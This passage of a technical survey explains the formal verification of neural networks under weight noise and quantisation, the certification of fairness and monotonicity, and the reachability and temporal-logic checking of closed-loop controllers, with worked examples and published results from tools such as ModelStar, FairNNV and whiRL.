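A tool can combine these methods. According to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, NNV that year first ran the network on a fixed number of sample inputs to look for a counterexample. If it found none, it tried the relaxed method, then a tighter approximation, and finally the exact method where feasible.

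In the 2025 competition, tools built on zonotopes or star sets ranked behind α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. The zonotope tools PyRAT and CORA came third and fourth, and the star-set tools NNV and nnenum came fifth and sixth. Tumlin and colleagues accept that specialised tools may do better on particular benchmarks, and present the range of networks and properties NNV3 covers as its main strength.

### Noise in the weights

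All of these proofs treat the weights as constants, but the weights on a device can differ from the ones that training produced. Engineers often quantise a network, storing its weights with fewer bits, which rounds every weight. Memory faults, imprecise analogue hardware and deliberate attacks can also change weights. A certificate for input noise does not cover these changes.

The small network shows how the two kinds of noise differ. Keep the input fixed at (10, 6) and let each of the four weights in the hidden layer change by up to δ. The values that enter the two ReLUs become

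4 + 10·ε1 + 6·ε2

2 + 10·ε3 + 6·ε4,

where ε1 to ε4 are the changes in the weights. In the worst case the gap between the two units shrinks from 2 to 2 − 32δ, so the network keeps class A as long as δ is below 1/16. The weights range from −1 to 1, so this is about 3% of their range. The seed's 9% tolerance to input noise would not have revealed this limit. The effect of a weight error depends on the size of the input that it multiplies, which is why errors in the weights on x1 count for more here.

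*ModelStar* (Zubair, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) turns this calculation into a general method, which is now part of NNV3. It gives each weight error its own variable in a star set, and the variable's direction is that error's effect on the layer's output. When the input is a single point and only one layer has noisy weights, the resulting set is exact for that layer, because the layer's output is linear in its weights.

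A large layer would need a huge number of variables, so ModelStar can merge them into one per neuron. In the small network, 10·ε1 + 6·ε2 becomes a single variable that ranges from −16δ to 16δ. This merge loses no information because neither weight affects the other neuron. Zubair and colleagues prove that the same holds for any fully connected layer in which each error affects only one neuron. They tested a handwritten-digit classifier whose first layer has 802,816 weights but only 1,024 neurons. In a convolutional layer, a single weight affects many outputs, so merging discards the links between those outputs.

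The analysis also stops being exact when the input to a noisy layer is itself a set, either because the network's input is uncertain or because an earlier layer has noisy weights too. For example, multiplying a weight of 1 + ε1 by an input of 10 + α1 produces the term ε1·α1, which no star set can represent exactly. ModelStar replaces such products with ranges, which introduces some over-approximation.

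Tumlin and colleagues tested ModelStar on 100 images of handwritten digits from MNIST, using a network with five hidden layers. They let every weight in the fourth layer vary by up to 0.2% of that layer's weight range. This is roughly the rounding error of 8-bit storage, whose 256 levels are about 0.4% of the range apart, so rounding moves a weight by at most about 0.2%. ModelStar proved that 69 of the 100 images keep their correct class. An earlier method, from *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations* (2020), proved this for 13. The 31 images that ModelStar couldn't verify may also keep their correct class, because the later ReLUs again introduce over-approximation.

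ModelStar also verified more images than the 2020 method in the original experiments. When Zubair and colleagues varied the weights of the first layer by 0.03% of their range, ModelStar verified 189 of 200 images and the 2020 method verified 52. With noise in the third and fourth layers together, ModelStar verified all 200 at some noise levels where the older method verified none. The older method's code was not at its published address, so Zubair and colleagues wrote their own version, and the results for that method depend on their version being faithful. Their version was faster than ModelStar in many of the tests.

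One test on VGG19, a large image classifier, varied all 103 million weights of the first fully connected layer by 0.01% of their range. ModelStar verified 15 of 20 images, while the older method verified 8. When the weights varied by 1% of their range, verification took two hours per image on average.

In a convolutional network for digits, ModelStar verified all 20 test images with noise of 0.5% in the first layer and 0.2% in the second, but only about 0.05% in the third and 0.03% in the fifth. Zubair and colleagues attribute most of the drop to merging variables, which ModelStar did only from the third layer onwards. The lower figures therefore do not show that the later layers are more fragile.

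Some of the results are narrower than their labels. For ACAS Xu, Zubair and colleagues checked whether a network still satisfies the usual safety properties when its weights vary, but only at the midpoint of each property's input region, so a bar labelled "property 3" in their results covers a single encounter. The test on 69 MNIST images was similarly limited because it included rounding errors in only one layer, while a quantised network has them in every layer.

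### Rounded arithmetic and flipped bits

A quantised network also rounds its intermediate results, which ModelStar does not yet model. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) argues that verification has to account for this rounding, as it does for floating-point code. Engineers often choose the number of bits after training, so the same network may run in several versions that need separate proofs.

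An analyst can bound how far each version's outputs stray from those of the original network instead of verifying each version from scratch. Debbas and colleagues pass one zonotope through the original network and another through the quantised one, then subtract the results. A single step at each hidden neuron of the quantised network accounts for both rounding and the largest and smallest numbers the format can hold. They tested 10 ACAS Xu networks at 6, 8 and 10 bits, in regions of five sizes around one input.

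In the smallest region, where each normalised input varies by 0.012, constrained zonotopes gave error ranges with an average width of 1.4, compared with 8.5 for an existing tool, QEBVerif, in the mode that Debbas and colleagues tested. In the largest region, where each input varies by 0.102, constrained zonotopes gave the wider ranges, with an average width of 706 compared with 435 for QEBVerif. Plain zonotopes gave wider ranges than constrained ones throughout, but took about two thousandths of a second.

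Bounds with widths in the hundreds give little information about quantisation. At the second-largest size, the zonotope bounds changed by less than 0.3% between 6 and 10 bits, although the actual rounding errors must differ greatly. Most of the looseness probably comes from the undecided ReLUs, which become more common as the region grows. Bounds can also widen because the two zonotopes use separate variables for the same input. Subtracting the small network's h1 + h2 from itself in this way, with 10% noise, gives a range of −2 to 2 instead of zero. This probably contributes little here, because the average width for plain zonotopes hardly changed when Debbas and colleagues tried shared input variables.

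Flipped bits are a different kind of error from rounding. In a signed 8-bit weight, flipping the highest bit changes the value by half of the representable range, about 250 times the 0.2% in the ModelStar test. A single flip can produce only eight different values, but a range wide enough to include this change would also include every value in between. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) therefore treats resistance to such flips as a separate property.

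## Can fairness and monotonicity be proved?

Unlike the ACAS Xu properties, which a single encounter can refute, fairness and monotonicity each compare a network's outputs for two inputs. No single loan application can show that a lender's network is unfair, because fairness depends on how the answers given to two applicants compare. Monotonicity requires that, of two applicants who differ only in their credit history, the one with the better history does not get the lower score. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, call such requirements 2-safety properties because a violation consists of two runs of the same network.

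| Requirement | What it compares | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Flip test | Two records that differ only in a protected attribute, such as gender | Both get the same class |
| Individual fairness | Two records that differ in the protected attribute and by at most ε in each other feature | Both get the same class |
| Monotonicity | Two records that differ only in one feature, such as credit history | The record with the better value scores at least as high |
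| Group fairness | The rates at which two groups get a favourable answer | The rates are close enough |

Different papers call the flip test counterfactual fairness, dependency fairness, causal fairness or individual fairness. It differs from robustness bias, which compares output classes. Group fairness is not a 2-safety property, because it depends on how common each kind of applicant is.

### Joining two copies of a network

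A verifier built for single runs can check a pair of runs if the analyst joins two copies of the network into one that takes the inputs x and x′ and returns f(x) and f(x′). The precondition relates x to x′ and the postcondition compares the two outputs, so the comparison becomes an ordinary specification. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) describes a version in which the copies share every input that must be equal. Bollig writes the flip test as a formula of linear arithmetic over two such runs, which makes it decidable for any ReLU network.

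Suppose the small two-input network scores loan applicants, with x1 as credit history, x2 as debt and h1 − h2 as the score. Monotonicity in credit history fails if there are values x1′ ≥ x1 and x2 for which

h1(x1′, x2) − h2(x2) < h1(x1, x2) − h2(x2).

The copies share x2, so the h2 terms cancel, leaving ReLU(x1′ − x2) < ReLU(x1 − x2). This is impossible because ReLU never decreases. The query is therefore UNSAT for all inputs, and the proof needed no seed.

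A verifier that bounds each copy separately would miss this. If x1 lies between 9 and 11 and x2 between 5.4 and 6.6, each copy's score lies between −0.2 and 4.2, so from these ranges alone the difference could be anywhere from −4.4 to 4.4. The true difference is x1′ − x1, which lies between 0 and 2.

Newer methods therefore track the difference between the two copies through the layers. Biases cancel, and if the values entering the same ReLU in the two copies differ by d, the values leaving it differ by an amount between 0 and d. This bound is tight when the sign of d is known and loose otherwise. SABRE, a tool presented in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), therefore splits the problem by whether d is positive or negative. On 817 problems, it solved more than tools that split on the state of a ReLU in one copy. It remains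 incomplete, and the problems concern global robustness, which requires nearby inputs anywhere in a region to give nearby outputs. Still, tracking differences in the same way proves in one step that the small network is monotonic.

The second copy doubles the number of ReLUs, which squares the maximum number of combinations of active and inactive units. For a network with 50 ReLUs, that maximum rises from about 10^15 to 10^30. Athavale and colleagues also run a separate query for each class, because the solver Marabou cannot directly express "the classes differ".

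Monotonicity of a score can be proved without the second copy. A ReLU network is continuous and piecewise linear, so its score never falls as x1 rises if the slope in x1 is zero or positive in every linear piece. A designer can also guarantee this in advance, for example by allowing only non-negative weights on every path from that input to the score. Wurm notes that regulation requires monotonicity in credit scoring, insurance pricing and parts of clinical decision support. Since checking an arbitrary trained network is as hard as certifying robustness, Wurm considers it reasonable to build monotone networks or to repair violations during training.

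### A guarantee around one person's record

*Correct-By-Construction* (2025) distinguishes local individual fairness, which covers regions around given inputs, from global individual fairness, which covers the whole input space. The local version is much easier to verify because the person's record and the network's answer to it are known, so only one of the two runs being compared varies. The query is then an ordinary robustness query over a box that spans both values of the protected attribute and is narrow in every other dimension.

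FairNNV, now part of NNV3, checks such boxes with star sets. Tumlin, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *FairNNV*, tested it on three datasets, with 100 randomly selected people for each network. One was Adult Census, which contains records from the 1994 US census. The networks predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and gender is the protected attribute. In their 2026 evaluation of NNV3, Tumlin and colleagues report these results for two networks:

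| Change allowed in other features | Certified, hidden layers of 16 and 8 | Time | Certified, one hidden layer of 50 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (flip test) | 89% | 0.78 seconds | 87% | 0.72 seconds |
| 0.02 | 84% | 1.06 seconds | 84% | 5.76 seconds |
| 0.05 | 69% | 2.17 seconds | 71% | 21.75 seconds |
| 0.10 | 22% | 5.53 seconds | 27% | 98.70 seconds |

The 2026 paper gives the times as averages per person, but they may be totals, because in 2024 the flip test took between 0.56 and 0.68 seconds in total for 100 people on Adult networks.

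The score is the share of people for whom FairNNV returns "fair". The rest include both proven violations and cases that the tool could not settle, so they are not all known to be unfair. In the 2024 experiments, for example, everyone left when a 600-second time limit expired was counted as unknown.

Some of the uncertified people may have been misclassified. The tutorial code in *Fairness Verification (FairNNV)*, from the tool's developers, VeriVITAL, requires the network to give the person's true label throughout the box. A man whom the network wrongly places in the low-income class would then fail the flip test even if it also placed him there as a woman. The accompanying documentation instead describes a comparison with the network's original prediction, so it is unclear which check produced the published scores. The scores are more consistent with the true-label check. On all nine networks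 in the 2024 paper, the flip-test score is within five percentage points of the test accuracy, which is about what one would expect if gender or age almost never changed an answer and nearly all the failures were misclassifications.

This would be easy to settle for the flip test without a verifier. Gender has two values in these data, so 200 runs of the network would show exactly how many of the 100 people get a different answer when only their gender changes.

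Misclassification cannot explain the fall to 22% and 27%, because the networks are about 85% accurate. But a failure at 0.10 may have nothing to do with gender. The box also contains people who have the same gender as the original person but differ in other features. If the features range from 0 to 1, a change of 0.10 in age is about seven years, and the other features can change at the same time. Different predictions for two such people may be reasonable. Repeating the analysis with gender fixed would show how many of the failures are ordinary robustness failures.

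The same problem affects a surprising result about debiasing. In 2024, Tumlin and colleagues retrained three Adult networks with adversarial debiasing, in which a second network is trained to predict a person's gender from the first network's output, and the first is penalised when the prediction is correct. Disparate impact, the ratio between the two groups' rates of favourable predictions, improved by 0.05 to 0.15, but the share of people certified as individually fair generally fell. Tumlin and colleagues suggest that debiasing may not carry over to inputs unlike the training data. Another possibility is that it moved people closer to the decision boundary, which would lower the certified share whatever their gender.

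ProF, introduced in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026), is designed to produce a certificate. It takes a trained network and a set of records around which the network should be fair. It first adjusts the earlier layers so that similar people produce similar internal values. It then solves a mixed-integer problem for changes to the last layer that make the network provably give one answer throughout each record's neighbourhood. The proof covers only those neighbourhoods, so Ma and colleagues also tested the repair more widely. On average, it removed 95.93% of the unfairness on the full datasets and 93.16% across the input space, compared with 71.44% and 72.67% for the best earlier method. These test results do not guarantee fairness for a new applicant.

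### A guarantee for everyone

A fairness certificate for 100 people does not cover the next applicant. A global certificate does, but fairness must be defined carefully. A network can pass the flip test on every input, for instance by ignoring the protected attribute. If other continuous features may vary too, no useful classifier can be fair everywhere, because a tiny change in those features can flip the decision at a class boundary, where noise tolerance shrinks to zero. Monotonicity avoids this problem because it allows a better credit history to turn a refusal into an approval and forbids only the reverse.

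Athavale and colleagues deal with the boundary by requiring agreement only if the network is confident about at least one of the two inputs:

for all x and x′, if x and x′ are similar and the confidence at x exceeds κ, then F(x) = F(x′).

Confidence is the highest probability that a softmax layer assigns to any class. In the small network, changing each input by up to 0.5 moves h1 − h2 by at most 1.5. A difference of 1.5 corresponds to a confidence of about 82%, so the network is robust to such changes at every input where its confidence is higher.

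To check the property, Athavale and colleagues join two copies of the network and replace the softmax with straight-line segments that Marabou can handle. This replacement can introduce an error of about 0.01 for two classes but 0.51 for ten, so the method suits networks with few classes. They tested networks with up to 50 neurons, including one trained on German Credit, which classifies 1,000 people as good or bad credit risks, and another on COMPAS, which concerns whether defendants will reoffend.

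| Network | Protected attribute | Confidence above | Verdict | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Gender | 0.5 | Proved fair | 10 seconds |
| German Credit | Age | 0.5 | Proved fair | 11 seconds |
| COMPAS | Gender | 0.5 | Violated | 7 seconds |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.5 | Violated | 18 seconds |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.99 | Violated | 26 seconds |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.999 | Proved fair | 171 minutes |

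With two classes, confidence is never below 0.5, so the German Credit proofs cover practically every possible applicant. They may have been easy to obtain, because the network does little better than approving everyone. It is 71% accurate, and about 70% of the people in the data are good risks. The last COMPAS proof, by contrast, is limited to defendants for whom the network's confidence is close to 1. The violation at 0.99 is more informative because it shows that, somewhere in the input space, changing ethnicity reverses a prediction made with more than 99% confidence.

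Other tools divide the input space and check each part:

- Fairify, by Biswas (2022), in *Fairify*, prunes the network separately for each part, removing neurons that have no effect there, and gives the smaller network to an SMT solver. The result is a certificate or a counterexample for that part. Biswas evaluated it on 25 networks from four sources.
- Libra, the tool from *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (2019), first runs a forward analysis to divide the inputs. It then works backwards from the classes to find out whether people who differ only in the chosen feature can end up in different ones. The parts are independent, so many processors can share them, and the output is a map of the regions where the network is fair and where it is biased.
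- The tool from *FairQuant* (2024) bounds the outputs with symbolic intervals, which keep track of how each neuron depends on the inputs, and refines them where they are too loose to decide fairness. It also calculates the share of individuals whom the network provably treats alike.

Maps of where a network is fair, and percentages of the input space where it is, are more useful than a single yes-or-no verdict, because one unfair region is enough to refute a global property even if no real applicant falls in it.

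According to *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness*, global certification had scaled only to networks with a few dozen hidden neurons. The paper proposes a compromise between local and global guarantees. It certifies fairness for every distribution within a limited distance of the observed distribution of people, so the guarantee still holds if future applicants differ moderately from past ones.

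### Discrimination through other features

Suppose a lender's network never receives the applicant's group. It approves anyone with an income above 30,000, but requires more than 35,000 from residents of one district. Incomes in both groups are spread evenly between 20,000 and 40,000. One fifth of group A and four fifths of group B live in that district. The network then approves 45% of group A and 30% of group B. It still passes the flip test on every possible input, because changing the applicant's group cannot change its answer.

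Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, reject the flip test as a definition of fairness because a developer can satisfy it trivially by withholding the protected attribute, an approach they consider insufficient and possibly harmful. Borca-Tasciuc, Guo and colleagues (2023), who develop verifiers, also warn that removing sensitive inputs does not ensure fairness, because other variables such as ZIP codes can reveal them.

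An analyst can also protect the features that reveal the protected one. Libra allows this for indirectly sensitive features such as ZIP code. In the lending example, a flip test on the district finds a violation at an income of 32. This approach works when a few known features stand in for the protected one and have no legitimate use, but not for income, which a lender needs even if it differs between the groups.

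The flip test also differs from counterfactual fairness in its original, causal sense. Kusner and colleagues, who introduced the term, defined it using a causal model. Under their definition, the prediction should be the same if the person had belonged to the other group, even though other facts about that person might then have been different too. In the lending example, a member of group B might have lived elsewhere as a member of group A. The flip test holds the district fixed, so it misses the effect of group membership on where someone lives. It can also produce people who do not exist. The Adult Census data record whether someone is a husband or a wife, and flipping only the gender turns a husband into a female husband. A causal test would change both entries, but its result would depend on a causal model that the data alone usually cannot confirm.

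A flip-test certificate therefore proves that, for the inputs it covers, the protected attribute has no direct effect on the network's answer, which is a narrower property than fairness. This is useful to know when the network receives the attribute as an input, as the Adult Census networks do, because training may have taught the network to use it. A violation is also useful because it identifies a specific pair of records that the network treats differently.

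### Comparing whole groups

Demographic parity, a common version of group fairness, requires the disadvantaged group's approval rate to be at least a fraction γ of the other group's rate. Boetius and colleagues give 0.8 as a common choice for γ. In the lending example, the ratio is 30/45, or about 0.67, so the lender fails at that threshold.

To prove such a statement, Boetius and colleagues split the input space into boxes. If the network approves everyone in a box, the algorithm adds the box's probability to a lower bound on the approval rate. If the network refuses everyone in it, the algorithm lowers the upper bound, and it splits undecided boxes further. It can stop before it has decided every box. For example, if the bounds show that the lender approves between 28% and 32% of group B and between 43% and 47% of group A, the ratio is at most 32/43, or 0.74, which already proves a violation.

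FairSquare, an older tool, also gives sound proofs from boxes, but relies on slower SMT solving to refine them. Boetius and colleagues solved problems in less than a minute that FairSquare could not solve in 15 minutes. VeriFair uses samples, so its verdict holds only with a chosen probability. Justicia translates the question into stochastic satisfiability, in which some variables are random and the solver calculates how likely a formula is to be true. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks Against Group Fairness* (2021) presents a method that learns a Markov chain, a simpler probabilistic model, from the network. In a comparison on feed-forward networks, the method took less than a second on each, while FairSquare finished none within the time limit and VeriFair took 62 times as long on average. The method is faster than FairSquare partly because its guarantee, like VeriFair's,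 is only probabilistic.

All these results depend on the assumed distribution of applicants. The 2021 comparison ran FairSquare and VeriFair with independent features, which removes any link between group and district. Under that assumption, the lender in the example would approve both groups at the same rate and pass with a ratio of 1. A group-fairness proof can therefore rule out discrimination through correlated features only if the distribution includes those correlations, which an analyst has to estimate from data.

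## When does a network need properties about time?

Fairness and monotonicity compare runs of a network that don't affect each other, but in many applications one run affects the next. When a network steers a vehicle, each output changes the vehicle's position and so changes the network's next input. A network that sets the sending rate for internet traffic influences the delays it later receives as input. A recurrent network stores values from earlier inputs, so it can give different outputs for the same input. A requirement on such a network may concern a whole sequence of outputs, so checking each output separately may not be enough.

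For example, let x be a vehicle's distance in metres from the centre of its lane, with negative values on the left. At each step a controller outputs a correction u, and the next position is

x + u + w,

where w is a disturbance, such as wind, of at most 0.1 in either direction. A simple specification for a single output is that the correction must always point back towards the centre. The controller u = −2.5x meets it at every position, but it overcorrects. Starting from 1, and with no wind at all, the vehicle moves to −1.5 and then to 2.25. The controller u = −0.5x meets the same specification and brings the vehicle close to the centre. To tell the two apart, an analyst has to include the plant, which is the engineers' term for whatever the network controls. The network and the plant together form a closed loop.

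### Never, eventually and within k steps

Temporal logic can express the important requirements for a loop like this one. Suppose the vehicle starts within 1 metre of the centre and uses the controller u = −0.5x.

| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| The vehicle is never more than 1 metre from the centre | G ¬(\|x\| > 1) |
| It eventually comes within 0.25 metres | F (\|x\| ≤ 0.25) |
| Whenever it is more than 0.5 metres away, it is back within 0.5 metres in at most two steps | G (\|x\| > 0.5 → (X \|x\| ≤ 0.5 ∨ X X \|x\| ≤ 0.5)) |

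In the last formula, the large deviation acts as the request and the return as the response. Bollig gives a similar example, in which a variable must soon fall back below a critical threshold, and notes that such specifications are hard to verify because they combine time with arithmetic.

Linear temporal logic counts steps. Signal temporal logic instead attaches intervals of real time to the operators, which suits machines that move continuously. A pendulum benchmark that Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe can be written as

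G[0.5, 1] (0 ≤ θ ≤ 1),

which means that the angle θ must stay between 0 and 1 radian from half a second after the start until one second after it.

Signal temporal logic can also measure by how much a run meets a requirement. If the vehicle's distances from the centre are 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 metres and the limit is 1.2 metres, the margin is 0.2 metres, the smallest gap between a distance and the limit. A negative margin would mean a violation. A simulation gives the margin of one run only, so to bound the margin of every run, an analyst needs the set of positions that the vehicle can reach.

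### Why errors grow in a loop

A network with two ReLUs can compute the controller exactly:

u = 0.5·ReLU(−x) − 0.5·ReLU(x).

The next position is then 0.5x + w. If |x| starts at no more than 1, it is at most 0.6 after one step, then 0.4, 0.3 and 0.25 after the next three. It stays within 0.25 from then on, because 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.225. All three formulas therefore hold.

An analysis that handles the network and the plant separately can miss this. It finds that x lies between −1 and 1 and u between −0.5 and 0.5. If it then adds the two ranges as though they were independent, its bound on the next position is 1 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.6. This bound pairs the position x = 1 with the correction for x = −1, which pushes the vehicle further out. The bounds for the following two steps are 2.5 and 3.85. Intervals cause the same problem inside a single network, but in a loop each step starts from the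 inflated result of the one before.

Dividing the starting positions into smaller pieces does not help for long. Even if the vehicle starts exactly at the centre, the disturbance gives x a small range after one step, and the bound passes 1 metre at the fifth step. The analyst would have to keep dividing the set as the loop runs.

Zonotopes and star sets do better, because they record how u depends on x. The table gives the bound on |x| after each step.

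| Step | True bound | Approximate star set | Zonotope | Independent intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.85 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.74 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 3.85 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 5.88 |
| In the long run | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | No limit |

The zonotope loses some precision at each ReLU, since x can have either sign. It still proves that the vehicle stays within 1 metre of the centre, because the controller shrinks the error faster than the analysis adds to it. But it cannot prove that the vehicle comes within 0.25 metres of it.

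### Unrolling the loop

Bounded model checking turns a question about k steps into a question about one larger network. *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) presents whiRL, a tool that does this for networks trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The user specifies the possible starting states, the allowed transitions, and which states are good or bad. whiRL then combines k copies of the network into one, requires each copy's input to be a possible successor of the previous copy's input, and passes the result to the solver Marabou.

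For a "never" property, the solver looks for a sequence that contains a bad state. For an "eventually" property, it looks for a run that, like the one at the pedestrian crossing, ends in a loop and contains no good state. Eliyahu and colleagues point out that a run could also avoid good states forever without looping, and that their search can't detect such a run.

If a network has n neurons, the worst-case computation grows from 2^n for one copy to 2^(kn) for k copies. The approach is practical mainly because the networks in computer systems are often small. Their inputs are a few statistics that engineers have chosen, rather than thousands of pixels.

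One of these networks is Aurora, which controls how fast a computer sends data over the internet. It has 48 neurons, and its 30 inputs are three statistics for each of the last ten time steps. One of the statistics, the sending ratio, is the number of packets sent divided by the number that arrive. Aurora used hyperbolic tangent activations, which Marabou does not support, so Eliyahu and colleagues replaced them with ReLUs and retrained the network. They report that the new version earned similar rewards. They let the loop start in any state and checked four properties.

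| Network conditions | Requirement | whiRL result, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Eventually change the sending rate | No violation found up to k = 10 |
| Excellent | Eventually increase the rate | Violated at k = 2 |
| At least half of all packets lost | Decrease the rate at once | Violated at k = 1 |
| At least half of all packets lost | Eventually decrease the rate | No violation found up to k = 8, timed out at k = 9 |

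In the counterexample to the second property, Aurora keeps lowering its sending rate on an excellent connection until it reaches the minimum, then stays there. Checking the last property took seconds up to k = 3 and hours at k = 7 and 8, and exceeded the 24-hour limit at k = 9.

These checks deliberately use a loose model of the internet, in which any new measurements within the stated range can follow each action, even if no real connection would produce them. Because the model is an over-approximation, proofs remain valid, but a counterexample may describe a connection that could not exist.

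Eliyahu and colleagues also checked Pensieve, which chooses the picture quality for each four-second piece of a streamed video. One of its inputs is the number of pieces left, which falls at every step, so no state repeats and a search for loops would find none. They looked instead for runs of a fixed length k without a good state. For every k from 2 to 8, they found a video that Pensieve streams at the lowest quality although the connection is fast. The longest lasts 36 seconds. They found no case in which Pensieve keeps choosing higher quality on a very slow connection, and the longest of those checks took about an hour. A bounded check is less of a compromise for Pensieve than for Aurora, because a short video ends after a few steps.

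They suggest that the difference comes from the reward, which heavily penalises pauses in playback and so taught Pensieve to be cautious on slow connections but not to make full use of fast ones. They also ran whiRL on Aurora during training. The two properties for which whiRL found no violation in the finished network already passed after the first of seven training episodes, and the other two failed throughout. More training of the same kind was therefore unlikely to fix those failures.

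### Proofs without a time limit

If a bounded search finds no violation in k steps, step k + 1 is still open. One way to cover all future steps is k-induction, which needs two queries:

- Base case: can a run from a starting state violate the property within its first k states?
- Induction step: can k successive states that satisfy the property, anywhere in the model, lead to one that violates it?

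If both verdicts are UNSAT, the property holds forever. For the vehicle with the 1-metre limit, k = 1 is enough, because any position within 1 metre leads to one within 0.6 metres.

Some properties need a larger k. Suppose the vehicle starts within 0.6 metres of the centre, the model includes positions up to 2 metres away, and the specification forbids distances between 0.7 and 0.9. With k = 1, the induction step fails because the permitted position 1.4 can lead to 0.7. The vehicle can never reach 1.4, but the query covers every position in the model. With k = 2, the proof succeeds because only a position at least 1.2 metres out can lead into the forbidden band, and only a position at least 2.2 metres out, which the model excludes, can lead to such a position.

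An invariant, which is a condition that holds in every starting state and that every transition preserves, often gives a shorter proof. Here |x| ≤ 0.6 is an invariant, and it rules out the forbidden band without unrolling. Invariants can also extend a finite calculation. Four steps of reachability analysis show that the vehicle comes within 0.25 metres, and one more query shows that it then stays there. Independent intervals can't prove any such bound because they turn a limit of c into 1.5c + 0.1, which is always larger than c.

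*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) added k-induction and a search for invariants to whiRL. The resulting version, whiRL 2.0, can prove a property for runs of any length, which the original could not.

However, at least one published result for Aurora was wrong. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) presents a newer tool, Reinfier, which found that Aurora violates the last of the four properties. Under heavy packet loss, the network does not always eventually lower its rate. The paper reports that whiRL's developers confirmed the mistake, and attributes it to an incorrect encoding of the property, so the solver may have correctly answered a query that did not express the requirement.

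In the formula the paper gives for "eventually" properties, Reinfier's counterexample is a finite run of distinct states, none of them good. Such a run shows that the good state can be delayed, but does not prove that it never comes. The developers' confirmation is therefore stronger evidence of an error than Reinfier's verdict alone.

With latency close to its minimum, Reinfier needed a sending ratio of at least 50.11, or about 98% packet loss, to prove that Aurora eventually lowers its rate, whereas the original property required this from 50% loss. Reinfier found the same threshold for lowering the rate immediately. The two requirements are identical when k = 1, so the search may have looked only one step ahead.

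### Networks with memory

Aurora remembers the past because its input includes the last ten measurements. A recurrent network has no such fixed window. It updates a stored value at each step, and an early input can affect the output long afterwards. A small example stores one value s, which starts at 0, and receives an input x between −1 and 1:

new s = ReLU(0.5·s + x).

Unrolling shows that s is at most 1 after one input, 1.5 after two and 1.75 after three. Each extra input requires another copy of the network, so no finite number of copies covers sequences of every length. The invariant 0 ≤ s ≤ 2 covers them all with a single query about an ordinary feed-forward network, which checks whether the new s can exceed 2 when s is at most 2 and x is at most 1. The new s is at most 2/2 + 1 = 2, so the bound holds.

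Not every recurrent network has a fixed bound. If the factor is 1 instead of 0.5, s can grow by 1 at every step. The condition "s is at most t after t inputs" is still an invariant, but it changes with time. It is useful when the input sequence has a known maximum length, such as a limit on the number of words in a message.

Checking an invariant is much easier than finding one. When many stored values influence each other, separate bounds on each may not be enough, and the solver then needs a condition that links them. No method can succeed in every case because even basic questions about recurrent networks are undecidable, as Bollig explains. Eliyahu and colleagues considered the early work on finding invariants promising, but expected networks that interact with an unpredictable environment to require much more. Their own tool handles only feed-forward networks.

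### Plants that move continuously

A real vehicle moves continuously, and differential equations describe its motion. Its controller usually reads the state at regular intervals and holds its output constant in between. Reachability analysis of such a system first computes the set of possible network outputs from the set of possible states at a sampling time. It then computes a set that contains every path the vehicle can take until the next sampling time, and repeats both steps from the states reached there.

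Many tools use Taylor models to preserve the connection between the state and the controller's output. A Taylor model describes the current state as a polynomial in the starting state, plus an interval that covers the remaining error. In the lane example, the position after one step is 0.5·x₀ + w, where x₀ is the starting position. This formula already includes the controller's correction, so the analysis can't pair a position with the wrong correction.

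Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, went further and turned the network itself into a set of differential equations. Their method applies to networks with smooth activation functions, such as the sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). For a fixed number z, the function g(t) = σ(zt) satisfies

dg/dt = z·g·(1 − g), with g(0) = 0.5.

After one unit of time, g equals σ(z). If z is 2, for example, g rises from 0.5 to about 0.88. Verisig therefore replaces the sigmoid with this equation, run for one unit of artificial time while the plant's state stays fixed. This turns a network with L layers of N neurons into a hybrid system, which switches between sets of differential equations. The system has L + 1 modes and 2N variables. Existing tools for hybrid systems can then analyse the network and the plant together.

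Ivanov and colleagues verified two controllers in this way. One drives a car with a weak engine up a hill, and the other flies a four-propeller drone (a quadrotor) to its goal without hitting obstacles. They trained networks of increasing size for the car and compared Verisig with mixed-integer programming, which had to approximate each sigmoid with straight lines. Mixed-integer programming was faster on small or shallow networks, but its running time grew exponentially with the number of layers. Verisig's running time grew linearly because it repeats the same calculation for each layer.

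### The 2026 competition

The annual ARCH-COMP competition has a category for neural networks that control continuous or hybrid plants. Four tools took part in 2026, with 12 benchmarks run on the same hardware. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which extend zonotopes to curved sets. CROWN-Reach combines the bound propagation of α,β-CROWN with Taylor models, JuliaReach combines Taylor models with zonotopes, and immrax uses intervals and polytopes. The organisers describe the event as friendly and do not rank the tools.

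The table gives the number of variables in each plant, the number of times the controller acts before the specification ends, and the results. When several tools returned the same verdict, it gives the fastest and slowest times.

| Benchmark | Plant variables | Control steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | Verified by all four tools, 0.1 to 3.2 seconds |
| Cart with rotating weight, three controllers | 4 | 10 or 20 | All three verified, 0.04 to 66 seconds |
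| Unicycle model of a car | 4 | 50 | Verified by three tools, 7 to 11 seconds |
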